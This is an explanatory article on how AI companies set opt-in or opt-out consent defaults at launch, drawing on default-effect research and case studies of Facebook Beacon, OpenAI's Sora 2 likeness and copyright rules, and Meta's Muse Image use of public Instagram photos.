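# Why AI deployment policies get set by backlash, and whether opt-in defaults would help

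## Opt-in, opt-out and how companies set policy at launch

Before a company releases a product that involves people's photographs, messages or purchases, it has to decide what happens to everyone who never opens the settings. AI companies face this decision often, and in 2025 and 2026 several of them changed their policies within days of launch because of public anger. By July 2026, American public radio was covering the issue. Here & Now's *Opt in or opt out?* (2026) discussed Meta's image generation tool for Instagram, which Meta had already paused, and the wider complaint that people must switch off AI features they never switched on.

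The choice between opt-in and opt-out is a question about defaults, which economists and psychologists were already studying in the early 2000s, in pension enrolment and organ donation. Companies were also launching features and retreating after a backlash before today's AI products existed, as Facebook did in 2007 with its advertising feature Beacon.

### What a default is

An online hardware shop might have a checkout box marked "Send me the weekly newsletter". The default is what happens to a customer who does nothing. If the box starts empty, the shop has an opt-in rule, and customers get the newsletter only if they agree. If the box starts ticked, the shop has an opt-out rule, and customers get it unless they refuse. The shop could also hold the order until the customer answers yes or no, which is an active choice with no default. All three designs offer the same two options.

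*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) defines the default effect as the difference between what people choose under an opt-out version and under an opt-in version. If 70% of customers get a newsletter when the box starts ticked and 40% when it starts empty, the default effect is 30 percentage points. The meta-analysis pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. For yes-or-no outcomes, the opt-out version raised uptake by about 27 points on average. Across all the datasets, the opt-out version clearly raised uptake in 46, had no significant effect in ten, and lowered uptake in two.

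A launch default is the default a company sets on the day it releases a product or feature. Decision Science News, a blog on decision research, uses "default configuration" for the group of settings that determine how consumers first encounter a product, and a launch default is one of those settings. The launch default is part of the company's usage policy, which covers what people may do with the product, who may do it and with whose material. Backlash is public objection by users, affected people, organised groups, the press or officials after release.

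### Why people stay with the default

Effort is the most obvious reason people keep a default. Unticking a box takes a second, but a customer who wants to leave the newsletter later may have to find the account page, remember a password and confirm by email. *Rethinking Nudge* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, 2020) adds a less visible reason, the effort of getting informed. To decide whether to untick the box, the customer needs some idea of what the newsletter contains and how often it comes. For AI products this second reason is probably the stronger one, because few people could tell, even after an hour's reading, how it would affect them if a company trained a model on their conversations.

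The evidence on effort is mixed. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) reports an experiment in which the default multiplied the odds of agreeing by 0.47 and obstruction (making one answer harder to reach) multiplied them by 0.38. Participants reported more control when one of the answers was obstructed, so a company may learn little about how much control its users have by asking whether they feel in control. But effort cannot fully explain why defaults work. *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior* describes a large randomised trial of an electricity tariff with time-based prices. Significantly more households ended up on the tariff when they were enrolled by default, although leaving took only a phone call or a visit to a website.

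A customer may also read the ticked box as advice, since the shop knows its own newsletter and presumably thinks most people would like it. Researchers call this effect endorsement, and it depends on trust. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults worked less well on people who doubted the motives of whoever had set them. An AI company with a poor reputation would lose some but not all of this effect.

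Defaults also set the starting point from which people judge options as gains or losses. Psychologists call this reference dependence, or endowment. A customer who finds a newsletter box already ticked may see unticking it as giving up the discount codes. If the box had started empty, the same customer might have thought first about a crowded inbox. *Partitioning default effects* (2011) reports three experiments in which endowment played a major part. The default changed the questions people asked themselves, and those questions shaped their preferences.

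Jachimowicz and colleagues tried to find out which of the three mechanisms contributes most to default effects. Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design would have triggered each mechanism. Studies rated higher on endorsement or endowment had larger default effects, but those rated higher on ease did not. They advise caution about the result for ease because few of the studies varied how hard it was to switch, which differs a great deal among real systems. The result is therefore almost no help in predicting the effect of a default that users must go through four menus to change.

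All of these explanations assume that the customer noticed the box, but many people don't. *On site*, a 2001 article by Bellman, Johnson and Lohse, cites a survey in which 69% of American internet users did not know that they had agreed to be on email lists. *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects*, a study of Medicare Part D, the American drug insurance programme for older people, attributes two-thirds of the variation in whether people made their own choice to temporary changes in each person's attention. On that account, whether someone overrides a default in a given year is largely a matter of chance.

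Across the four experiments in *The Limits of Defaults*, defaults had a marked advantage when people had to decide quickly, but little or none when they had longer. If this holds outside the laboratory, a notice that vanishes after a few seconds is close to the best way to get agreement from people who would otherwise refuse. Pre-ticked boxes don't always work, though. *Defaults versus framing* (Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues, 2023) repeated a 2002 study of consent questions on web forms and found no default effect.

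### Who chooses and who is harmed

The person who sees the newsletter checkbox is also the person who gets the emails, but with AI products, the person who makes the choice is often not the person it affects. How far the two are separated depends on whether the launch default determines whose likeness people may use, whose data the company may collect or train on, or who may use a risky capability.

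An opt-in setting for a product's users doesn't protect third parties, the people a product affects who aren't using it. Suppose the hardware shop invites customers to post photographs of their new kitchens, and one shows a neighbour in a dressing gown. The customer and the shop chose to share the photograph, but the neighbour is the one embarrassed. An image generator makes the problem worse, because its user can place the neighbour's likeness (a person's recognisable face, body or voice) in a kitchen the neighbour never entered. Opt-in helps the neighbour only if the company has to get the neighbour's own agreement. Films and cartoon characters raise a similar problem for rightsholders, who own the copyright in them.

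Customer data is closer to the newsletter. The shop holds each customer's purchase history, and if it sells the history or trains a model on it, any harm usually falls on the same customer who could have refused. An opt-in rule fits that case well, but it fits less well when the data is about someone else, as when a customer has an order delivered to a friend, whose address the shop now holds, or when someone describes a patient to a chatbot.

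Sometimes a platform, rather than the user or the AI company, sets the consent signal, which is known as delegated consent. This can outweigh individual decisions. According to *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), opt-outs from AI training cover 60% to 95% of a website vendor's sites when the vendor sets them by default, and at most 2.1% when site owners must switch them on.

Releasing a risky capability is like selling lock-picking tools. The buyer and the shop both agree to the sale, but a householder down the road gets burgled. A consent box doesn't prevent this, because a burglar will tick it. But the shop can control who gets the tools. Under gated access, a company gives a product only to people or organisations that apply and that it approves. As with an opt-in rule, people who do nothing stay out and third parties such as the householder have no say, but the company decides which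 applicants get in.

### Facebook's Beacon

Facebook launched Beacon on 6 November 2007. When a Facebook member bought a cinema ticket or booked a holiday on a partner's website, Beacon told the member's friends. Facebook (2007) announced 44 partner sites that day and promised members a prompt asking whether they wanted to share. The announcement did not mention that Beacon would share the activity if the member didn't respond. In *Marek v. Lane*, a statement in the litigation that followed, Chief Justice John Roberts (2013) wrote that members could stop a post only by clicking an icon in a pop-up window that disappeared after about ten seconds. The Associated Press's *Facebook to end Beacon tracking tool in settlement* (2009) gives about 20 seconds and adds that many people never noticed the window.

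With either figure, users had little time to decide and could easily miss the choice. Charlene Li, an analyst at Forrester Research, told Story and Stone (2007), in *Facebook Retreats on Online Tracking*, that Beacon had broadcast her purchase of a table and that she had seen no opt-out box. According to *Facebook retires once-embarrassing Beacon advertising system* (Los Angeles Times, 2009), the best-known victim had bought his wife a diamond ring, and she and all his friends learned of it from Facebook.

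The political group MoveOn.org opened a petition on 20 November, and more than 50,000 members signed it within nine days. On 29 November, 23 days after launch, Facebook moved to an opt-in rule under which Beacon would share nothing without the member's explicit approval each time. Chamath Palihapitiya, a Facebook vice president, told Story and Stone that the company would not add a switch to turn Beacon off altogether, but six days later it did. In an apology published with the switch, Facebook's *Announcement* (2007), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the opt-out system had let Beacon share whatever a member forgot to decline, and that the company had taken too long to change it.

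Few members had complained about Beacon. Kirkpatrick (2007), in *About Face(book)*, counted 68,000 people in the petition group on the day of the apology, out of 57 million active members, or roughly one in 840. A year earlier, more than 700,000 had protested against News Feed, which shows people their friends' activity on the site. Facebook apologised and adjusted the feature but kept it, and members came to like it. Executives expected members to come to like Beacon too, which gave them a reason to wait.

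So the number of protesters does not explain which rule changed. Beacon also faced other pressure. Overstock.com, which had sold the ring, stopped running the program until Facebook made it opt-in, and two privacy groups were preparing complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency.

The new default addressed the complaint about friends seeing purchases, but partner sites could still send the information to Facebook. Zuckerberg promised only that Facebook would not store actions a member had declined to share, "even when partners send them to Facebook". Roberts describes Beacon also reporting the activity of people without Facebook accounts, and Privacy International's *Facebook's Beacon ad programme tracks non-users across the web* records the company's reply that it deleted data it could not match to a member. These people had no Facebook settings, so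 no default for members could have protected them.

In August 2008, nineteen people sued Facebook and several of its partners. Their proposed class covered only people whose information Beacon had disclosed during the month or so of the opt-out rule. In September 2009, the parties submitted a settlement under which Facebook would close Beacon permanently and pay $9.5 million. The better date for the closure is 2009, since both Associated Press and Roberts treat it as a term of the settlement. Judge Procter Hug's appeal opinion in *Lane v. Facebook* (2012) suggests at one point that Facebook had shut Beacon down before the suit, but it also describes the two sides as deadlocked in mediation over whether to end it permanently. How much the lawsuit achieved is harder to judge, since by Associated Press' account the service had never really caught on.

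About $3 million of the settlement went to lawyers, administration and payments to the named plaintiffs. The other $6.5 million or so went to a new foundation for online privacy, whose three-person board included Facebook's director of public policy. Ordinary class members, 3,663,651 by Facebook's count, got nothing. An equal split of the $6.5 million would have given each about $1.77. The class had grown because the settlement also covered people affected after the switch to opt-in, who then lost the right to sue. Roberts noted that the plaintiffs' lawyer had conceded that nothing in the deal would stop Facebook from restarting the program under another name.

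The trial court approved the settlement in March 2010, the appeal court upheld it in September 2012, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2013. The settlement was itself opt-out, binding every class member who did not ask to leave. Facebook notified members mainly by email, and 108 of them, about one in 34,000, asked to leave. The trial court counted that small number in the settlement's favour, though people who miss a pop-up about their own shopping could as easily miss an email about a lawsuit.

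## OpenAI's Sora 2: three consent rules in one video app

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator, on 30 September 2025 with three consent defaults, whereas Facebook's Beacon had one for all its members. Living people stayed out of other users' videos unless they opted in. Characters from films, cartoons and games were available unless their owners opted out. Dead public figures were also available, and OpenAI's launch documents gave their families no procedure for objecting. Three days after the release, OpenAI announced a new rule for characters, and over the following two weeks it began letting estates opt out. In March 2026 it announced that it would close the Sora app.

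### How each rule worked

Sora 2 turned a written description into a video of up to ten seconds, with sound, which users could post to a scrolling feed like TikTok's. The app was invitation-only at first. To appear in videos, a user recorded what OpenAI called a cameo. Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025) reports that new users filmed themselves from several angles and recorded themselves speaking. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), only the person in the cameo could decide who else could use it. That person could withdraw permission at any time, see every video made with the cameo (including other users' unpublished drafts) and delete any of them.

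Sora's videos were not supposed to show real people who had not recorded a cameo. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), a safety document from launch day, says the app would not generate public figures from a written description, would block videos of other real people who had not consented through a cameo, and would restrict uploads of photographs showing realistic people. Because consent came from the person in the video, the rule could protect third parties while still letting people who wanted the exposure appear. The boxer and influencer Jake Paul, for example, let the public use his cameo, according to *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a law review post on Sora.

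Rightsholders had to do more work for less protection. *OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025) describes a form for asking OpenAI to block a specific character or flag a particular video. OpenAI would not accept a single request covering all of a studio's works, as eWeek's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* reports, so a studio with hundreds of characters had to name each one. OpenAI seems to have honoured the requests it got. Disney opted out, and eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2* treats its case as evidence that the system worked. The rule for music was stricter, as the app blocked attempts to imitate living musicians or existing songs by default.

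Sora 2 users could make videos of dead public figures such as Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy and Kurt Cobain without asking anyone for permission. OpenAI told PCMag that it would "allow the generation of historical figures". Futurism compared this statement with the company's promise to block public figures.

These differences were deliberate. "Our general approach has been to treat likeness and copyright distinctly," OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the Wall Street Journal, according to Music Business Worldwide.

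### From the notice to the reversal

OpenAI began telling talent agencies and studios about the opt-out during the week before launch, according to Babu's *OpenAI's new Sora video generator to require copyright holders to opt out* (2025). Newcomer's *Hollywood Sees OpenAI Turning its Back on the Movies* calls the notice terse. OpenAI's executives had courted the same studios a year earlier, but this time the company held hardly any meetings, partly because it feared leaks and had shown the app to few of its own staff.

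The two sides disagree about what OpenAI said about actors. *Hollywood-AI battle heats up, as OpenAI and studios clash over copyrights* (Lee and Masunaga, 2025) cites two unnamed sources who said that actors would be in Sora 2 unless they opted out. OpenAI denied it. The A.V. Club's *Hollywood agents say Sam Altman double-crossed them* summarises a Hollywood Reporter article in which agents said that OpenAI had promised some agencies an opt-in and told others they would have to opt out. An agency executive quoted in Cho's *How Sam Altman Played Hollywood* called the company "purposely misleading". The system card and the Journal's report from the day before launch support OpenAI on this point, since both describe an opt-in for living public figures. But the agencies may well have heard something different on the phone. WME, which represents Oprah Winfrey and Michael B. Jordan, told OpenAI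 that all its clients were opting out.

After the app opened, users quickly filled it with characters from *South Park*, *Dragon Ball Z*, *Rick and Morty* and *SpongeBob SquarePants*, Cartoon Brew reported. One clip showed SpongeBob cooking illegal drugs. Another, described in Axios' *Sora shows tech is still moving fast and breaking things* (2025), showed a generated version of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, watching a parade of Pokémon and hoping Nintendo wouldn't sue.

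On Friday 3 October, Newcomer published an interview with Varun Shetty, OpenAI's head of media partnerships. Shetty defended the opt-out as creative freedom for users and said OpenAI had to keep up with competitors who were doing the same. A few hours later, in *Sora update #1*, Altman promised to give characters a rule close to the opt-in that living people already had. Rightsholders would be able to set conditions on a character's use or forbid it, and those who allowed it would get a share of future revenue. Altman gave no date beyond "soon" and warned that some unwanted videos would still get through.

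Most of Hollywood's public statements came after this post. Charles Rivkin, chairman of the Motion Picture Association, demanded "immediate and decisive action" the following Monday, and two more big agencies and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA made similar statements that week. So the organised campaign that many accounts treat as central did not prompt Altman's Friday post. Press coverage, private complaints and the risk of lawsuits are likelier causes, though the public evidence doesn't show which of them mattered.

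The new rule did not end the complaints either. OpenAI set up filters for well-known characters and a team of reviewers to remove what the filters missed. In November it was still responding to complaints from a Japanese trade association that represents Studio Ghibli, Bandai Namco and Square Enix, according to Fortune (2025).

### What OpenAI could have known

Altman wrote that OpenAI had spent a lot of time on the question before launch, but had learned more from the release because it could now "do more than just theorize". A few days later he told reporters that people had responded differently once they saw actual videos. *OpenAI wasn't expecting Sora's copyright drama* quotes him as saying, "It felt more different to images than people expected." In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he said that a funny picture of someone has less emotional force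 than a lifelike video, so rightsholders wanted tighter limits on video than on images. He also said that most of the rightsholders who had contacted him were keen to have their characters in Sora, but admitted that his sample was biased.

OpenAI probably had to release the app to learn some of this. Users made far more videos than it had expected, many of them jokes for a few friends, and Altman concluded that no advertising model could cover the cost. The rightsholders' reaction seems easier to have predicted. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery had already sued other AI companies over their characters, and the agencies' talks with OpenAI had turned contentious before launch. A critic quoted by Fortune said that "much of this seems foreseeable".

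A small test might also have been enough. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team* recounts that the developers had not expected cameos to matter much, but the feature took over the feed within days of an internal trial. In the same period, OpenAI could have shown a few studios sample clips under a confidentiality agreement, though this would have risked a leak, which OpenAI most wanted to avoid.

### The theory that the opt-out was a publicity stunt

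Some critics think OpenAI never meant to keep the opt-out. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *After successful Sora PR, Sam Altman switches from opt out* calls the reversal predictable and argues that the company plans its launches to get as much media coverage as possible. Futurism's *Opting In to Opt Out* credits the free use of famous characters with taking Sora to the top of Apple's App Store.

The timing fits this theory. Studios got about a week's notice, the characters flooded social media while the app was climbing the chart, and OpenAI then withdrew the rule. OpenAI also had a precedent in its image generator, which had gone viral earlier in 2025 with pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025) notes that Sora reached a million downloads in under five days.

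Other evidence suggests that OpenAI did not plan the reversal. Cameos, which were opt-in, had taken over the internal feed, so the company had reason to expect a hit without anyone else's characters, and each extra video cost it money. Shetty's explanation, that OpenAI was keeping up with competitors, also accounts for the opt-out rule. He was still defending that rule on the day it ended, which would be odd if the company had already planned to drop it. When Stratechery's interviewer asked whether the episode had vindicated the "move fast and break things" approach, Altman said no, though he was unlikely to say yes in any case. OpenAI knew that rightsholders might object, since it had written to them about opting out. That shows it was willing to have a fight, but nobody has produced evidence that it planned to reverse the rule.

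### The dead get an opt-out

Altman's post of 3 October did not change the rule for dead people. The following Tuesday, Zelda Williams, daughter of the actor Robin Williams, asked people to stop sending her AI-generated videos of her father. Kelly Carlin-McCall, daughter of the comedian George Carlin, was getting emails about such videos every day. When asked about these families, OpenAI cited "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures. It said that representatives of "recently deceased" public figures could ask for their likeness to be left out, but it did not say what counted as recent, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025).

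Users made Sora 2 videos of Martin Luther King Jr., who had been dead for 57 years, stealing from a grocery shop, fleeing the police and making monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech. Gutierrez (2025) quotes King's daughter, Bernice, calling the use of his image "demeaning". On 16 October, OpenAI and the King estate announced that OpenAI had paused videos of him. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* (2025) reports that OpenAI now accepted that public figures and their families "should ultimately have control" over their likeness, and that other estates could ask for the same treatment.

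Estates therefore got an opt-out, while living people had an opt-in and rightsholders had the promise of something close to one. If a family did nothing, users could keep making videos of their relative. The King estate, a corporation that manages his legacy, got a joint statement. A less famous family would have to discover the videos, learn that it could object, and prove that it had the authority to do so. Even well-resourced estates struggle with the volume. Adam Streisand, a lawyer for several celebrity estates, compared policing such videos to whack-a-mole.

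The free speech argument for treating the dead differently has some force. Requiring an heir's permission for every historical figure would rule out Napoleon, since nobody could grant it, and would let descendants veto satire of dead politicians. But OpenAI could have required permission only for people who died within a set period, such as the 70 years for which California law gives heirs rights over a celebrity's likeness. A 70-year rule would have covered King, Williams and Carlin while still letting users depict Napoleon.

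### When the opt-in failed

The strongest rule, opt-in, covered living people, but it did not always work. Users generated videos with the face and voice of Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, without his consent. He raised this with SAG-AFTRA, and on 20 October the union, Cranston, OpenAI, two talent agencies and the agents' trade association published a joint statement. In the text released by SAG-AFTRA (2025), OpenAI expressed regret for the "unintentional generations" and said that it had strengthened its filters. The statement also confirmed that opt-in had been OpenAI's policy for voice and likeness from the start. News reports that called this a new opt-in policy were misleading, because OpenAI had kept its existing rule and tried to enforce it better.

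Enforcing an opt-in is harder for a video generator than for a mailing list, where a shop can leave people out by not adding them. Sora's model could produce recognisable people whether or not they had signed up, so OpenAI had to detect each one and block the video. It checked the user's request before generating anything, then checked the frames and sound afterwards, though either check could miss someone.

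The system card reports how well some of these filters worked on thousands of prompts designed to defeat them. They stopped 98.4% of nude or sexual videos that used a person's likeness. The results include no figure for ordinary-looking videos of people who had not agreed to appear, which was the failure that affected Cranston. OpenAI warned that some violations might get past its safeguards, but without a published failure rate, outsiders could not tell how much protection the opt-in provided. Cranston had a union and one of Hollywood's largest agencies to pursue his complaint, which most people in his position would not have.

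OpenAI later relaxed the rule itself. Under *Creating with Sora safely* (23 March 2026), users could upload photographs of family and friends and turn them into videos after attesting that the people shown had consented. OpenAI applied stricter content filters to these videos than to cameos, but the people shown no longer had to do anything to be included and might not know that they had been.

### What American law required

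When Sora 2 launched, the United States had no general federal law on the use of a person's likeness. Most states have a right of publicity, which lets people stop others from using their voice or likeness, typically for commercial purposes, but the details vary. California had gone further in 2024 with a law requiring performers' consent for digital replicas. Living people, but not the dead, can also sue for libel. Ashkhen Kazaryan, a specialist in free speech and technology policy, told Rowe that OpenAI had to get consent from the living to avoid lawsuits, and that allowing videos of the dead was "their way of dipping their toe in the water". She also thought the Supreme Court would take years to settle whether Section 230, which usually shields platforms from liability for what their users post, covers videos that a company's own model generates.

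Copyright law is federal and much clearer about who needs whose permission. Jason Bloom, a copyright lawyer quoted in Haynes Boone's *Bloom in CNBC on OpenAI's Copyright Gamble* (2025), said that third parties normally need explicit permission and that an opt-out would be unusual. Warner Bros. Discovery likewise said in its response to Sora that owners "do not need to 'opt out' to prevent infringing uses". The main defence is fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying, such as parody. Courts decide fair use case by case, and it would have covered some Sora videos. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, expected many of the cartoon clips to infringe, and told CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025) that OpenAI was exposing itself to "quite a lot of copyright lawsuits".

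OpenAI used an opt-in for living people, whose legal rights depended on their state, and an opt-out for copyright owners, whose permission federal law already required. Legal risk alone would have been a reason to protect copyrighted characters at least as well as living people. OpenAI may have judged that studios would rather negotiate than sue, and for a while it was right. Fortune (2025) found no lawsuit over Sora by mid-November, and suggested that studios saw licensing income in AI video and that OpenAI had quickly addressed their concerns.

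The 20 October statement also committed OpenAI to supporting the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill that would ban unauthorised digital replicas of people's voices and likenesses. OpenAI had already backed the bill the year before, so this was a smaller concession than it looked. In March 2026, the Trump administration published a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA 'Strongly Supports' Trump's AI Policy Framework, Says Members 'Deserve Protection'* reports that the union welcomed the framework and agreed that courts should settle disputes over training on copyrighted works. The framework is a policy document and did not itself give anyone a new right over their likeness.

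### The Disney licence and the closure

Disney, which had opted out at launch, later agreed to license more than 200 of its characters for AI video and to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI. An opt-in rule is meant to produce bargains like this, in which the owner decides what the use is worth. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that the payment was entirely in stock warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, with no cash licensing fee. Disney's characters were due in the app in early 2026 but never reached users, according to 404 Media.

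On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Sora, and it went offline on 26 April. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI wanted a simpler product range. OpenAI told the BBC that it would concentrate on work such as robotics, while Reuters described coding tools and corporate customers as more lucrative (both reported in The American Bazaar, 2026). PC Gamer's *OpenAI discontinues Sora video generation app* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI also planned to end the developer version and drop video from ChatGPT.

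Sora's downloads and user spending had both fallen by then. Monthly downloads peaked at about 3.3 million in November 2025, according to data from the analytics firm Appfigures in PhotoWorkout's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Video App, Disney's $1 Billion Deal Collapses*. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) reports a 32% fall in December, which would leave about 2.2 million. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports a 45% fall by January.

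The dates don't strongly support the idea that the app failed because OpenAI took away the characters that had made it popular. OpenAI announced the tighter rule for characters on 3 October and strengthened its filters for living people by 20 October, yet downloads peaked in November. That peak is not conclusive, because the app started out invite-only and wider access could have raised downloads while existing users were losing interest. Figures on how often users came back before and after the filters tightened would be a better test, but nobody has published them.

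The Disney deal is stronger evidence against the theory. If Sora's problem was a lack of famous characters, the deal was about to give OpenAI legal use of more than 200 of them, but OpenAI closed the app anyway. Cost fits the record better as the reason for the closure. Within days of launch, Altman had said that advertising could not pay for the videos people were making and that some users would have to. Spending then fell, and OpenAI had other uses for its computing power.

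## Meta's Muse Image: public Instagram photos as AI material

Nine months after OpenAI launched Sora with an opt-in for living people's likenesses, Meta launched an image generator that used an opt-out. Muse Image, released on 7 July 2026 in the Meta AI app, WhatsApp and Instagram, was the first image model from the company's AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta had previously used models from outside suppliers such as Midjourney, according to Quartz. Meta AI users could type @ and the name of an adult's public Instagram account, and the model would work that person's photos into a new picture.

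Meta has since deleted the paragraph announcing the feature, but MacRumors' *Meta's New AI Image Tool Can Use Your Public Instagram Photos* (2026) quotes it. Meta suggested using the feature to design an event invitation or "mock up a collaborative creative concept". These examples suggest use among friends and colleagues, but users did not have to know or follow the person they named.

### How an account holder could refuse

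Meta included all public Instagram accounts by default, except those of users under 18. To opt out and keep a public account, a person had to use the Instagram mobile app, because the desktop version lacked the setting (Yona, 2026, *Meta's Muse AI Has Opted In Your Public Instagram Photos*). In the app, they had to open their profile, tap the three-line menu, choose "Settings and activity" and find "Sharing and reuse". The option to let people reuse content "on Instagram and with AI features at Meta" had separate switches for posts and reels (short videos), and both had to be off. The switch for posts also covered the profile photo.

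Some people could not do this at first. MacRumors' *Stop Others Using Your Instagram Photos in AI Prompts* (2026) told readers who couldn't see the setting to check again in a day or two, because Meta was still rolling it out. Meanwhile, other users may already have been able to tag them in AI prompts, and making their accounts private would have been the only way to refuse. Judging by the label, the switches also controlled ordinary reuse, such as remixing someone's reel, so people could not allow remixes while refusing to appear in AI pictures.

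Meta did not tell account holders when someone used their photos to make AI images. Android Authority's *Got a public Instagram account?* (2026) quotes the line in Instagram's help page that rules out notifications for AI content. Instagram may notify people when another account reuses their posts directly, according to Yona, so they could hear about a remix but not about an AI-generated picture of themselves. Images already made remained even if the account holder turned off both switches and went private. Someone who objected on the second day could stop new pictures but could not get a list of the old ones or delete them.

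The setting also belonged to the account that posted a photo, so a guest who appeared in a friend's public wedding album could not turn it off. Ticong (2026), in *Meta's Muse Image Faces Backlash Over Instagram Consent*, reports that Meta did not explain how the tool would handle a child in an adult's public post.

Meta does not seem to have limited the default to countries with weak privacy law. Engadget's *Here's how to block Meta from using your Instagram pictures* (2026) reports that the setting was already on in France.

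### The objections and Meta's first defence

Creative Artists Agency (CAA), one of Hollywood's largest talent agencies, complained to Meta on its clients' behalf. It wanted artists to be able to set terms, monitor how people used their likeness and prevent fake endorsements. Tubefilter's *Meta’s latest feature uses Instagram content for AI fodder* (2026) quotes CAA's demand that Meta make protection "the default on Muse Image, not the exception". On Thursday 9 July, SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, advised its members and all other Instagram users to opt out. Bueno Rebolledo and Dey's *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* reports that the union said it would accept nothing less than "a clear and conspicuous opt-in". Hannah Einbinder, an actor in the television series *Hacks*, told her Instagram followers that Meta had switched the feature on automatically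 and urged them to switch it off.

Privacy groups were more concerned with ordinary users. Privacy International told the BBC that AI companies treat people's images and data "as raw material to be exploited". Many users shared this worry, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Amid criticism Meta reins in new AI tool* (2026) describes a flurry of posts explaining how to opt out. During those few days, Meta's critics probably did more than Meta to tell people the setting existed.

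Meta first responded that people already had controls. A spokesperson said the company had built in safety guardrails "from day one", excluded private and under-18 accounts, and let adults opt out "with just a couple clicks". Opting out took about six taps by MacRumors' instructions, which is still quick, but Meta's defence did not address people who had never heard of the feature and so did not know there was anything to opt out of.

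Meta also told Axios, in *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*, that the tool had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people. Those protections matter, but CAA and the union were asking for consent. A cheerful picture of someone at a party they never attended could pass every filter without that person's consent. Alexandr Wang, the head of Meta Superintelligence Labs, told Axios that the company was receiving a lot of feedback and thinking about what to do next.

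### What Meta removed and what it kept

On Friday 10 July, about 77 hours after the launch, Meta wrote in a note added to its launch post, *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), that it had heard the feature "missed the mark" and that people could no longer use it. Facebook had taken 23 days to change Beacon's default.

Meta removed only the ability to name a public Instagram account in a prompt. Muse Image stayed in the Meta AI app and WhatsApp, and Instagram kept more than 30 AI effects for Stories. Meta still planned to bring the model to Facebook, Messenger and advertisers. In its note, Meta did not mention the pictures people had made during the three days.

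CAA and SAG-AFTRA had asked for an opt-in, which would have let Meta keep the feature for people who agreed to it. Meta removed the feature instead, and SAG-AFTRA still welcomed the decision. Removal was faster than building a permission system, and Meta lost little because the rest of the product still worked. Nobody outside the company knows which objection mattered most. Meta had other reasons to avoid a privacy dispute because, Tubefilter reports, it was facing a $1.4 trillion legal challenge from four state attorneys general over its data practices.

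The removal on 10 July stopped Meta from finding photos for users, but Muse Image still accepts uploads. One of Meta's suggested uses is restoring an old family photo, so the tool evidently handles pictures of people other than the user. Huard (2026) argues in *Meta’s Muse Image Backlash Isn’t the Win You Think It Is* that anyone who wants a fake picture of an acquaintance can save a public photo and upload it. Huard writes for DeleteMe, a company that sells privacy services and benefits from such worries, but she is right about this.

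### Does making a photo public imply consent?

The best evidence that Meta has permission to use public photos this way is in Instagram's terms. As quoted by Daily Maverick, they give the company a licence to modify users' posts and "create derivative works" from them, and an AI picture based on a photo could well be a derivative work. Popular Science's *Angry Instagram posts won’t stop Meta AI from using your content* similarly explains that users who post notices forbidding AI training had already licensed their work to Meta when they signed up.

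People with public accounts have also chosen to let strangers see their photos, and most presumably know that a stranger can take a screenshot. Someone could upload that screenshot to a rival's image generator, and the person in it would have no setting to prevent that. By that comparison, Meta offered more control than people usually get. In its statement on the removal, Meta made roughly this claim, saying it aimed to give people control over whether others could reference their public content.

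The licence is weaker support than it looks. It covers rights in the photograph, which usually belong to whoever took it, but not rights in the likeness of the person pictured, who may never have opened an Instagram account. The clause also limits the licence to uses "consistent with your privacy and application settings". Meta had just added the relevant setting and turned it on by default, so most people's supposed consent came from a setting they had never changed.

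Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the Guardian that people who posted photos years ago could not have expected an AI image generator to use them. Instagram had already recognised a version of this problem with ordinary reuse, which its help page limited to posts shared after reuse became available. The page's sentence about AI features had no such limit.

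J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen objected that if a public photo is enough, "very little remains off limits", as Common Dreams reports. This slippery slope argument is fair here because the same reasoning would let a company imitate the voice of anyone who had posted a video. Keeping an account public is also not an entirely free choice for many creators and small businesses, who need to be visible to earn a living, as Ticong notes. A fake endorsement would do the most damage to them.

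Someone who posts a public photo probably accepts being seen by strangers, but the photo is poor evidence that they also accept strangers making new pictures of them. Screenshots already made this harm possible, but people don't consent to something just because they can't prevent it. Implied consent is more plausible among friends who already send each other joke pictures, and Meta could have limited the feature to people who follow each other. Figures on how many account holders agreed when asked would be stronger evidence than any of these arguments, but Meta never asked them.

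### The camera-roll prompt

Meta had used an opt-in for a related feature less than nine months earlier. On 17 October 2025 it announced that Facebook would look through the photos on people's phones, including ones they had never posted, and suggest collages and edits. PPC Land's *Facebook introduces AI powered photo suggestions and automatic collages* (2025) reports that the feature started in the United States and Canada. ETCentric's *Meta AI Wants to Parse Your Camera Roll to Suggest Styling* describes a dialog box asking users to "allow cloud processing", which means letting Meta process the photos on its own computers. In April 2026, Meta extended the feature to the European Union and Britain, and its *Now Rolling Out* (2026) told people there, "You must opt in to use this feature".

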